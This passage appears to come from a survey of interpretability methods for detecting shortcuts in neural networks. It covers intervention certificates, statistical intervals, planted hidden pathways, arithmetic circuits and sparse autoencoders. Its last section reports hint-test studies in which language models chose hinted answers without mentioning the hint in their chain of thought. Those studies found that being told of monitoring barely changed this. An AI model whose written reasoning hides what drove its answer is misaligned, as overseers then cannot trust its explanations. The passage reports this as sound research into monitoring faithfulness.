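This takes six interventions, and no method can guarantee fewer, because each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list of 64 hypotheses. A version with two pointers and four digits to choose from has 4,096 hypotheses, and the procedure needed at most about 12 interventions on average.

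### What the stopping point guarantees

If the true hypothesis was on the original list, it remains at the end, because it always predicts the network's answer and so no test can remove it. The remaining hypotheses agree with one another on every intervention within the cost limit, so they all agree with the network there. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this a certificate. An inspector can check the stopping condition from the remaining hypotheses alone, without knowing which one is true.

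More than one hypothesis may remain. In the example, suppose the network treats the pointer as large if either cue indicates that it is. The inspector then has to change both the pointer's shape and its colour before the network selects the left digit, and needs a third change to test that digit. With a limit of two changes, the procedure stops with four hypotheses about the left digit. All four predict the same outputs for every input within two changes, but their predictions might differ for an input within three.

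A certificate describes what the network does, which may differ from what was intended. If the intended rule passes the tests, the network follows it for every intervention within the limit. Otherwise, the inspector has an edited picture on which the network breaks the rule.

Khanzadeh and colleagues applied the procedure to 18 networks with continuous hues, using ten pictures for each. Every network processed each digit in a separate part that ended in a single unit, whose value was the part's estimate of the digit's size. Nine networks had learned the task from data in which hue matched size to varying degrees. In another six, the researchers had trained each part to use a known mixture of shape and hue. The other three contained a bypass, described below.

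Continuous hues allow infinitely many hypotheses, and the researchers used exact optimisation to search all of them. They counted two hypotheses as agreeing if their output probabilities were within 0.05 of each other. For the 15 networks without a bypass, the procedure took an average of 13.6 interventions per picture to settle about 212 possible interventions. The average total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 when the inspector chose interventions at random under the same stopping rule.

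The list included the true hypothesis for 96% of the pictures. For these pictures, all 1,728 runs, across different cost limits and ways of choosing interventions, gave certificates that were correct when checked by running every allowed intervention. For the other 4%, the list had excluded the true hypothesis because a digit was written unusually, and 12% of the certificates were wrong.

The average of 13.6 interventions is for a cost limit of 0.5. The cost of recolouring a digit is the size of the change in its hue, and the cost of swapping it is 1, so these certificates cover only changes of colour. The limit also affects how serious a shortcut looks. For the networks trained with hue always matching size, the shape rule was wrong for 6% of interventions within a limit of 0.5 and 32% within a limit of 1, so an inspector who stopped at 0.5 might call the departure from the shape rule minor.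 Raising the limit to 1 increased the average number of interventions to 37.6, out of about 757 possible ones.

Each certificate also covers edits to only one picture. Certificates for ten pictures don't prove that the network treats an eleventh the same way, so the transfer premise still depends partly on how well the chosen pictures represent the others.

### A unit that the output ignores

The guarantee fails if the true hypothesis is missing from the list, and the bypass networks show how easily this can go unnoticed. In the red-and-green version, Khanzadeh and colleagues trained the pointer's unit to indicate the digit's size from its shape. The unit was right for 99% of digits whose colour did not match their size, so a probe would find the information the task requires. But the output does not use this unit. It gets its information about the pointer from a second part of the network,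 which learned to use colour.

When the inspector could only edit pictures, the procedure correctly certified that the network relies on the pointer's colour, which reveals the shortcut. The procedure had problems in white-box tests, where the inspector may also change the units. Under every hypothesis on the list, the pointer's unit controls which digit the network selects. That is false for these networks, so none of the hypotheses is true.

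In one run, the pointer was a 7 and selected a 9. The first four interventions correctly established that the network classified both digits by colour. To reach the left digit, the procedure then flipped the pointer's unit from "large" to "small". All the hypotheses predicted that this would make the network select the left digit, but it kept selecting the 9 and answering 1, so the inspector's edits to the left digit had no effect. The procedure counted each answer of 1 as evidence that the edited left digit looked large, and wrongly certified that either cue was enough for that digit.

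Flipping the pointer's unit and changing nothing else would have exposed the mistake. Every hypothesis predicted that the answer would change to 0, but it would have stayed at 1. The procedure skipped this intervention because it runs only those whose results the hypotheses disagree about. This can show which hypothesis is best, but it doesn't test the assumptions they all share.

In the version with continuous hues and a cost limit of 1, 97% of white-box runs on bypass networks ended in a void certificate, meaning one that some intervention within the limit contradicts. Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend a validation phase, in which the inspector tries random interventions that the procedure did not choose and compares the answers with the survivors' predictions. Twenty of these checks refuted 69% of the void certificates.

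That rate is about what we would expect if a void certificate were wrong on about 6% of interventions, since twenty random checks would then all miss with probability 0.94²⁰, or 0.29. Fifty checks would catch about 95% of void certificates. Passing only twenty is modest evidence. If the inspector starts with even odds that the certificate is void, and a void one passes 31% of the time, passing raises the probability that it is sound to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.155), or 0.76.

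Choosing every intervention at random would have been safer here, because it refuted every hypothesis on the list in 97% of the same runs. But for the networks the hypotheses did describe, it used about 15 times as much of the budget with picture edits at this limit and almost 50 times as much with white-box tests. It therefore makes sense to use targeted tests to choose among the hypotheses and to reserve part of the budget for random tests.

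### Confidence intervals that allow early stopping

People who run random tests rarely decide on a number of tests and stick to it. They look at the results as they come in, stop when the evidence seems strong enough, and investigate further wherever something has gone wrong. But an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they fix the number of tests beforehand, because someone who checks after every hundred tests has many chances to stop on a lucky result.

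In the method from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), the researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers, how much weight each gets, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. The quantity of interest, θ, is the average score over this weighted population. Interchange intervention accuracy is one example of θ.

The method produces an interval Cₙ after every test n, with the guarantee that

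P(θ is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted chance of error, such as 0.05. The simplest version divides δ among all possible stopping points. It allots δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) to the nth, and these amounts add up to δ. The interval extends on either side of the observed average by

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

After 5,000 tests with δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.046. A comparable interval with the number of tests fixed at 5,000 in advance would have a margin of 0.019, so the freedom to stop at any time more than doubles the width. A more elaborate version based on betting gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

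The researcher may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, and then correct for this by weighting each result:

weight = probability under the declared population / probability with which the researcher chose it

If a kind of intervention makes up 1% of the declared population but 10% of the tests, each result from it gets a weight of 0.1. Some tests must always be drawn from the declared population so that the weights don't become too large. The weighted average then estimates the original θ, and the guarantee still holds.

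### What the intervals certified

Asiaee first tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The best one kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network's answers matched the original's in 99.0% of tests. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify agreement of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141. When the chance of a swap rose to 50%, the same simplified network's agreement fell to 68.9%. A certified figure therefore means little unless the population of interventions is stated with it.

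The second experiment used GPT-2 Small, which had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified attention heads (components that move information between words) that seemed responsible. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted sentence, restored the activity of a chosen set of heads from the original run, and measured how much of the preference for "Mary" returned. Restoring all 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the preference on average, and the method certified a recovery of at least 95% after 357 tests.

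But after 840 tests, a set of only three heads also passed the 95% mark, recovering 96.4%. Both results can be statistically sound without showing what the other ten heads do. Asiaee says that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but cannot establish that the proposed explanation captures the model's causal structure.

Concentrating on suspected failures took more tests than random sampling in both comparisons. To certify a high score for one simplified network, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests, while a sampler that learned from past failures took 3,800. To show that another network's score was below 70%, random sampling took a median of 88 tests and the learning sampler took 118. This second network failed about 45% of tests, so random sampling found failures easily. A learning sampler should help more when failures are rare, as they often are with shortcuts, but these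 comparisons did not include such a case.

An average can also hide a shortcut. If shape and hue conflict in only 1% of the declared interventions, a network that uses hue will match the shape rule at least 99% of the time, and the method will correctly certify agreement above 95%. The bypass networks have a similar problem, since a certificate that is wrong on 6% of interventions would still pass a 90% threshold. A researcher testing for a shortcut should declare a population in which conflicts are common, or report the score on conflicts separately.

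### When variables have no unit of their own

The networks in the pointer task were unusually easy to intervene on because each digit had its own unit. In most networks, a variable is spread over many neurons, and an inspector has to find it before changing it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and a high-level model agree exactly under interventions, this does not show where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires an alignment between the network and the model, and Khanzadeh and colleagues accept that their procedure would first need to learn one.

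An intervention that changes an internal state can produce a combination of values that no real input would. This may activate what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but influences the answer under the intervention. The predicted answer may then come from this pathway instead of the ones the network normally uses.

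Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before. For example, after "The king from Paris said that", a model still preferred "he" to "she". Liu and Chen then used distributed alignment search to find where each model stored gender.

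With three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the planted pathway. The search had found an easier way to produce the right answers than using the model's own mechanism. In a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. High interchange intervention accuracy would have been misleading in many of these cases.

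Measuring how far the altered state was from ordinary states did not reliably identify the false successes. On the gender task, two common distance measures did worse than chance. Liu and Chen had more success by repeating each swap while keeping later neurons within the range they normally take when the model gives that answer. If the preference for the answer then shrank, the swap had depended on abnormal activity. For the same three kinds of pathway, this test ranked a false success above a real one 82% to 100% of the time.

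The fourth kind of pathway kept each neuron within its normal range, so only the combination of neuron values was unusual. On the three larger models, the test's score fell to between 39% and 70%, where 50% is chance. A refined version of the test did better on some models and tasks but failed on others.

Planted pathways show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps by standard methods relied on neurons outside their normal range. Qwen2.5-7B was the possible exception, since about 30% of its successes on the "is" or "are" task looked suspicious when the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions. The low figure is reassuring about the first three kinds of pathway, but not about pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of those false successes.

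Redundant pathways cause the opposite problem. Disabling one may change nothing, so an inspector could wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Redundant pathways and distributed representations often make it hard to prove that a component is strictly necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research.

Editing the input avoids many of these difficulties. A recoloured digit passes through the whole network normally, so the inspector doesn't have to know where anything is stored. In the bypass networks, picture edits correctly revealed the use of colour when white-box tests gave wrong certificates. Input edits cannot show how the network computes its answer, but ruling out a shortcut does not always require that. The edited picture must be realistic, since an odd edit can also push the network into states it would not normally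 enter.

### When the list of hypotheses is open

In the pointer task, the researchers had decided that only shape and hue could matter. Suppose a network instead relied on a small mark in the corner of the picture, like the copyright tag in the horse photographs. No hypothesis would mention the mark, and neither recolouring nor swapping a digit would change it. Random validation would miss it too, because it draws its checks from the same set of allowed interventions. The certificate could therefore be correct about shape and hue edits without revealing the shortcut.

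Trying more kinds of interventions matters as much as considering more hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that limiting the candidate explanations to a short list is an assumption, which researchers should report. If several explanations still fit, they should report all of them instead of picking one. The paper adds that when a network has redundant pathways that operate in different contexts, nobody knows in advance which kind of intervention will separate the explanations.

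An inspector can add hypotheses to the list by searching for unknown cues. For example, the inspector could start with patterns that a language model proposes for texts, then choose edits on which those patterns and the intended rule predict different answers. If validation results contradict every remaining hypothesis, the list is incomplete, and the inspector can look for what the surprising answers have in common.

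*Active Theory Learning for Automated Science* (2026) automates a similar cycle for cognitive science. Its system, ATLAS, trains a varied set of small neural networks as hypotheses about how a subject learns from rewards, then designs an experiment for which their predictions differ. It trains new networks on the result, so it is not limited to a fixed list of hypotheses. ATLAS recovered how simulated subjects learned using 5 to 10 times less data than random experiments required. However, these subjects made repeated choices between rewards, a much narrower setting than an audit of an image classifier, where the inspector may not know which features of the image to vary.

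## Algorithms and heuristics inside language models

In the pointer task, each digit had its own unit and the researchers knew the possible rules in advance. Neither is true of language models. They are transformers, networks whose layers alternately move information between words and process each word separately. Researchers have explained transformers most completely when the network is tiny and trained on only one task.

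### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 add up to 150, so the answer is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

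The network turns out to convert numbers into angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to adding hours on a clock, where the hour after 12 is 1. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. It then combines the two inputs using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

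and the matching formula for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). For the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1.

One frequency would separate the answers poorly, because the best wrong answer has a cosine of about 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. Different wrong answers score highly at each frequency, so only the right answer scores highly at all five.

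A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also ran two tests that the explanation could have failed. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

The group also measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and found a steady improvement that held-out accuracy had missed. Held-out accuracy jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

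Someone looking for the network to add the numbers and subtract 113 would have found neither step, although the network had not learned a shortcut. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, describes a second known solution that networks find, nicknamed the "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" above. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of one algorithm, which splits the problem into several easier ones and picks the answer that fits them all.

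Nguyen also studied multiplication with remainders, where earlier researchers had found a mix of all frequencies and no clear structure because of how they ordered the numbers. Every number except zero is a power of some fixed base, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so multiplication becomes addition once the exponents replace the numbers. Researchers who find no algorithm in a network may therefore have described its inputs in the wrong terms.

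### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of this kind to prove that a network reaches a minimum accuracy. Their transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies the number that gets the most. They trained 151 such networks, which were 99.9% accurate on average.

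The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip most of this work and assume the worst case for every part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover.

| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Split the network into its three paths and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
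| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

A proof that the model is correct on at least 95.3% of inputs rules out every shortcut that fails on more than 4.7% of them, including shortcuts nobody has thought of. The searches and lists of hypotheses in earlier sections could not do this. Rarer failures are still possible, and the proof needs an exact definition of the right answer for every input, which is available for finding the largest of four numbers but not for deciding whether an image contains a horse.

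A short proof that gives a useful accuracy guarantee supports a claim about the mechanism. High guaranteed accuracy alone is not enough, because the first row needs no explanation. Among proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues found higher guarantees for the networks that matched the explanation more closely.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this idea as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses it to compare two explanations of networks that learned a generalised form of modular addition. In one example, the newer explanation led to a guarantee of 100% and the older one to a guarantee of 0%. The older explanation might still be partly true, but it leaves too much unspecified to prove anything.

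Guarantees are harder to prove for larger networks because small unexplained errors multiply. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the calculation separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves guarantees for the parts of vision models that produce a given behaviour, but relies on verification software that cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

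Even very small networks can be hard to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) gives finding the position of the second-largest number in a list as an example of their tasks. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, it would be a major breakthrough to estimate the performance of one 432-parameter network from its weights as accurately as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

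### Does the model read the database?

Since nobody can prove such guarantees for a language model, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose a weaker check in *Beyond Accuracy*. Inspectors write down rules that the internal workings of any sound model should satisfy, then count how often a model satisfies them. Their example is translating English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. One request is for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy", but the table is called "backup" and the column is called "website". The model should find the right names in the schema, the description of the table.

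The researchers trained two copies of a language model with 33 million parameters, one with the schemas and one without them.

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct | Table and column names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The model in the first row had no schema to read, so its 93.5% must come from learning which names usually go with which requests. To see whether an internal check would expose this, the researchers made 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. A model passed on a pair if it met three conditions:

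1. Changing the word shifted the model's preference between the two candidate names by at least 0.4, measured in the model's raw output scores.
2. Restoring the word's original internal state in a single layer brought back at least 90% of that shift.
3. The layer that worked most often across all the pairs also worked for this one.

The model trained without schemas passed on 59 pairs, which is far below 93.5% but closer to the 76 on which the model trained with schemas passed. If an inspector has one of the two models and considers each equally likely, seeing it pass on one random pair raises the probability that it is the sound model, the one trained with schemas, from 0.5 to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.59), or 0.56.

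A model can easily meet the conditions without using the schema properly. The first counts a shift in either direction, so a model can meet it if an unfamiliar word merely disturbs its answer. The second may be met almost automatically in the early layers, because the two prompts differ only in that word. Restoring its state early on should therefore undo most of the change, whatever the model does with the word later. In the model trained with schemas, the first three layers accounted for 89% of the passes.

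The pass rates also depend on the chosen thresholds. The model trained with schemas stayed ahead by 10 to 20 points under several other settings, so the ranking is fairly secure. But a pass rate of 59% is meaningful only in comparison with another, and Habibi and colleagues say that the thresholds need calibrating on tasks where the mechanism is known. The results for each type of word change are even less precise, because each type had only 20 pairs. The difference between 75% and 70% on two of them is a single pair.

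The two models differed by 22 points on ordinary tests of whole queries, compared with 17 points on the internal check. Removing the schema from the input lowered one model's score from 94.0% to 0.0% and raised the other's. This test was simpler than the internal check and showed more about whether a model uses the schema.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

General-purpose language models learn arithmetic incidentally from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how they do it, mainly using the eight-billion-parameter model Llama3-8B. They gave it problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one neuron at a time with its activity on a different problem. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answers.

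Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when dividing the result by a certain number leaves a certain remainder. The researchers could sort 91% of the important neurons into types like these. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron adds a little to the right answer's score.

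Together, rules this crude can still single out one number. Suppose one group of neurons favours results from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third, so 158 is the answer.

To test the labels, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that matched the type's pattern, and by less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

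Other work has questioned whether these heuristics are an alternative to an algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes groups of neurons that each handle one digit of the answer, and a small preliminary study in the paper found the same kinds of heuristic inside those groups. The heuristics might therefore be the visible parts of a digit-by-digit procedure.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for different tasks, with features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A feature that repeats every 5 numbers tracks the remainder after division by 5, which is also one of the heuristics in the bag, so the two groups may be describing much the same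 thing at different levels.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama-3-8B's accuracy at multiplication depends on how the problem is presented. The model got 75.4% of multiplications right in symbols, 65.3% in word problems and 96.9% in Python code. If a model has learned multiplication, the form of the problem should not matter.

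The researchers identified the neurons that were important in all three formats. For problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

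Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit, and that failures occur because the circuit is in the wrong state. However, the model had already calculated the answer in the successful run, and the copied neurons came from the later layers, where a probe can read the answer in most layers. The transfer may have delivered a finished answer, so it is better evidence that the formats express the answer in the same way than that they calculate it in the same way.

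The neurons' labels also matched only partly across formats. The types assigned to a shared neuron in two formats overlapped by 75% on average, but only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types in all three formats. Someone who labelled a neuron from symbolic problems alone would often miss part of what it does in a word problem, so the transfer premise must be tested separately, even for a neuron with a clear pattern.

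### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2026) studies a task with a simple exact rule. The first of two lengths is larger if the logarithm of its number minus that of the second length's number, plus the same difference for the sizes of their units, is greater than zero. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute about +1.96 and the units −2. The total is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

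The models they tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy was high when the total was far from zero and dropped sharply when it was near zero. To find out why, the researchers fitted simple formulas that predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. The table shows how much of the variation three of these formulas explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In the close comparisons, one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

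| What the formula uses | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact total | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| The exact difference in numbers and in units | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

In close comparisons, then, the model's preference mostly follows two crude cues, and it tends to go wrong when they point in opposite directions.

Sasaki and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the two differences. Swapping these states between inputs changed the answers as predicted more often than swapping the other variables they tried. But the predictions came from the correct rule, which adds the exact differences, so the swaps are evidence that the model uses these two variables, but not that it uses them crudely. The researchers say that their methods do not rule out exact computation, which could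 exist alongside the heuristics.

### When heuristics amount to the intended structure

A mixture of partial rules is not necessarily a shortcut. The modular-addition network also combines partial rules. Each of its five frequencies leaves several answers nearly tied, and only the sum across all five singles out one answer. The invented rules that picked out 158 work in a similar way.

It matters whether the rules together give the right answer wherever the task applies, and whether they track the quantities used in the intended structure. The modular-addition network does well on the first criterion for every possible input. The models that compare lengths do well on the second, because the exact rule needs only those two differences, but they seem to lose too much precision to meet the first. An inspector who knows this can start with the inputs where the cues conflict.

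Whether a model has learned the intended structure also depends on what the task is said to require. If the model only has to add any two numbers below 500, a complete set of partial rules would be enough, and so would a lookup table. If it must follow a procedure that extends to longer numbers, rules about results between 150 and 180 are not enough. Nikankin and colleagues doubt that any set of heuristics would cover all possible results. They add that a model that reads digits one by one might work differently, because their models read a number such as 226 as a single unit, while the procedures people learn at school need separate digits.

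It is difficult to judge by eye whether a set of neurons implements a procedure, and a good fit to a proposed algorithm doesn't settle the question, because one network can fit several algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead compare two networks' internal states, which doesn't require describing either network's algorithm. They hand-coded six ways to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 variants of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.43 between networks that sorted the list first, and 0.01 between those networks and networks that counted duplicates.

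An inspector could build a reference network that follows the intended procedure and compare the trained network with it. A low similarity score would not prove that the trained network uses a shortcut, because it might use a different correct procedure, such as counting instead of sorting.

### Stand-ins with readable features

Arithmetic is unusual because so many of the neurons involved have recognisable patterns. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second, more readable network and interpret that instead. Ladner and Althoff (2026) study the two main kinds of replacement network in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*.

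A sparse autoencoder takes the internal state h of one layer, which in GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers for each word, and computes

features = φ(W₁h + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂ × features + b₂

The function φ sets most of the features to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b so that the reconstruction is close to h while only a few features are active. A transcoder has the same form, but it reads the input to one of the model's processing steps and predicts that step's output, so it replaces a calculation rather than a state. Another language model then reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a label for it, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

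The label describes the original model only if it fits the feature and the stand-in matches the model, and a readable label guarantees neither. Ladner and Althoff cite research in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights got label scores similar to those from trained networks, so the scores fail the dependence premise. They also warn that a stand-in with too few features may lack one for something the model uses. A list of sensible features therefore does not rule out a shortcut.

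The features also depend on the random seed used in training. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their features, according to earlier work cited in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show theoretically why training runs are likely to produce different features, and change the autoencoder's design to make the features more consistent across runs.

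*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's state and predict the next word. The other features each have little effect and mostly respond to rare details of wording. Ignoring them makes sense in a general description of the model but is risky in a search for shortcuts, because a shortcut may rely on a rare detail of wording.

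### Features that change with the wording

If a feature represents a meaning, it should stay active when someone rewords the sentence. Ladner and Althoff tested this on nine stand-ins for five models. They listed the 20 most active features for a sentence and for a reworded version, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The result is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no features in common.

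When a single word was replaced with a synonym, the average over layers was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the stand-in, which corresponds to keeping roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average was between 0.13 and 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 features. Ladner and Althoff write that almost all the dominant features change, but this describes the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, which kept about two. For most of the stand-ins, at least half of the features remained on average.

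Some of this turnover comes from counting only the top 20 features, since a feature that slips from 20th to 21st place counts as lost. The same thing can happen in the autoencoders that *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines, which keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, so a slight change in score can remove one.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far each stand-in's output can be from the model's. For each layer, they considered a continuous region around the states that the reworded sentences produce. They searched this region for bad cases to get a lower bound on the largest error, and used a formal verifier to prove an upper bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in the later layers, so the error itself grows, and not just the verifier's overestimate of it. In the last layers, they consider the mismatch arguably too large for meaningful interpretation.

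Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders to account for the verifier's bounds cut the proven maximum error by about 90%. Yet the verifier could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features under rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to the model itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the sentences in which they replaced one word with a synonym.

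A changed feature list can therefore indicate a fault in either the stand-in or the model. In the paper's main example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture", and a reworded version activates features for workplace culture. If the model still treats both sentences as biology, the stand-in is wrong, and a safety reviewer who relies on it could approve a dangerous request. If the model has also confused the two senses, the features correctly reflect its mistake. Comparing feature lists only for rewordings that leave the model's predictions unchanged would help separate these cases.

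## Explanations that models give in words

Most users of language models read explanations the model writes rather than lists of its features. These explanations are usually reasoning steps written before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT). Unlike a heatmap, a chain of thought can state a rule outright. But training mostly rewards steps that lead to good answers, whether or not the steps describe how the model reached those answers.

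### The hint test

Researchers look for omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model answers C the first time and A the second, the hint probably caused the change. If the reasoning for A discusses only the subject of the question, it has left out the likely cause of the answer.

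For *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models in December 2025, using hints that all pointed to wrong answers. In the main experiment, some hints imitated a system tag marking an answer as verified, and others said that a user who is usually correct believed the answer. When Mehta asked the models only to think step by step, they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference (21.8%).

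The 20.7% counts every trial with a hint, including those in which the model ignored it and so had little to report. By Mehta's totals, the models did not mention the hint in 3,008 of the 3,819 trials that had no instruction to report hints. They chose the hinted answer in 382 of those 3,008 trials, which is 13% of them and 10% of the 3,819. These figures may overstate how often hints influenced answers without being mentioned, because Mehta did not check what each model would have answered without the hint.

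Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint and whether it had influenced them. In the trials with no added instruction, the models said they had noticed it in 99.4% of responses, and Mehta concludes that they had deliberately not mentioned it. That conclusion is too strong, because the follow-up came in the same conversation and a model could find the hint by rereading the question, even if it had missed it the first time. Mehta acknowledges that asking about hints may itself prompt a yes.

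### Telling models to report hints

When Mehta instructed the models to look for hints and report them, the rate in the main experiment rose to 100%. A smaller experiment measured how this instruction affected the answers.

| Instruction | Mentioned the hint | Answered correctly | Chose the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 51.4% | 43.6% | 29.5% |
| Also told of monitoring | 45.9% | 44.1% | 35.0% |
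| Also told to report hints | 86.4% | 27.7% | 53.2% |

The models followed the wrong hints more often when they had to discuss them. But Mehta did not give each group the same questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions. The first row's 51.4% is far above the 20.7% in the main experiment, which used a different set of models and hints.

When the models received the same instruction but the question contained no hint, they still appeared to report a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials. Mehta takes this as over-reporting, but a program counted the mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "metadata". It would also have counted a response saying that the question contained no hints. Nobody checked the program's decisions by hand, so both the 68.2% and the 100% may be too high.

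Getting a model to mention a cue more often is an improvement only if it reveals more of the cue's influence on the model's answers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) therefore measures how often a model uses a cue, mentions it, and uses it without mentioning it. Adding a fixed vector to the internal state of Gemma-3 12B raised mentions from 47% to 54%. Use of the cue barely changed, and use without mention fell from 48% to 42%. The gain is real but small, and the paper warns that such a vector may only draw attention to one particular cue.

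### Anthropic's measurements and a re-run

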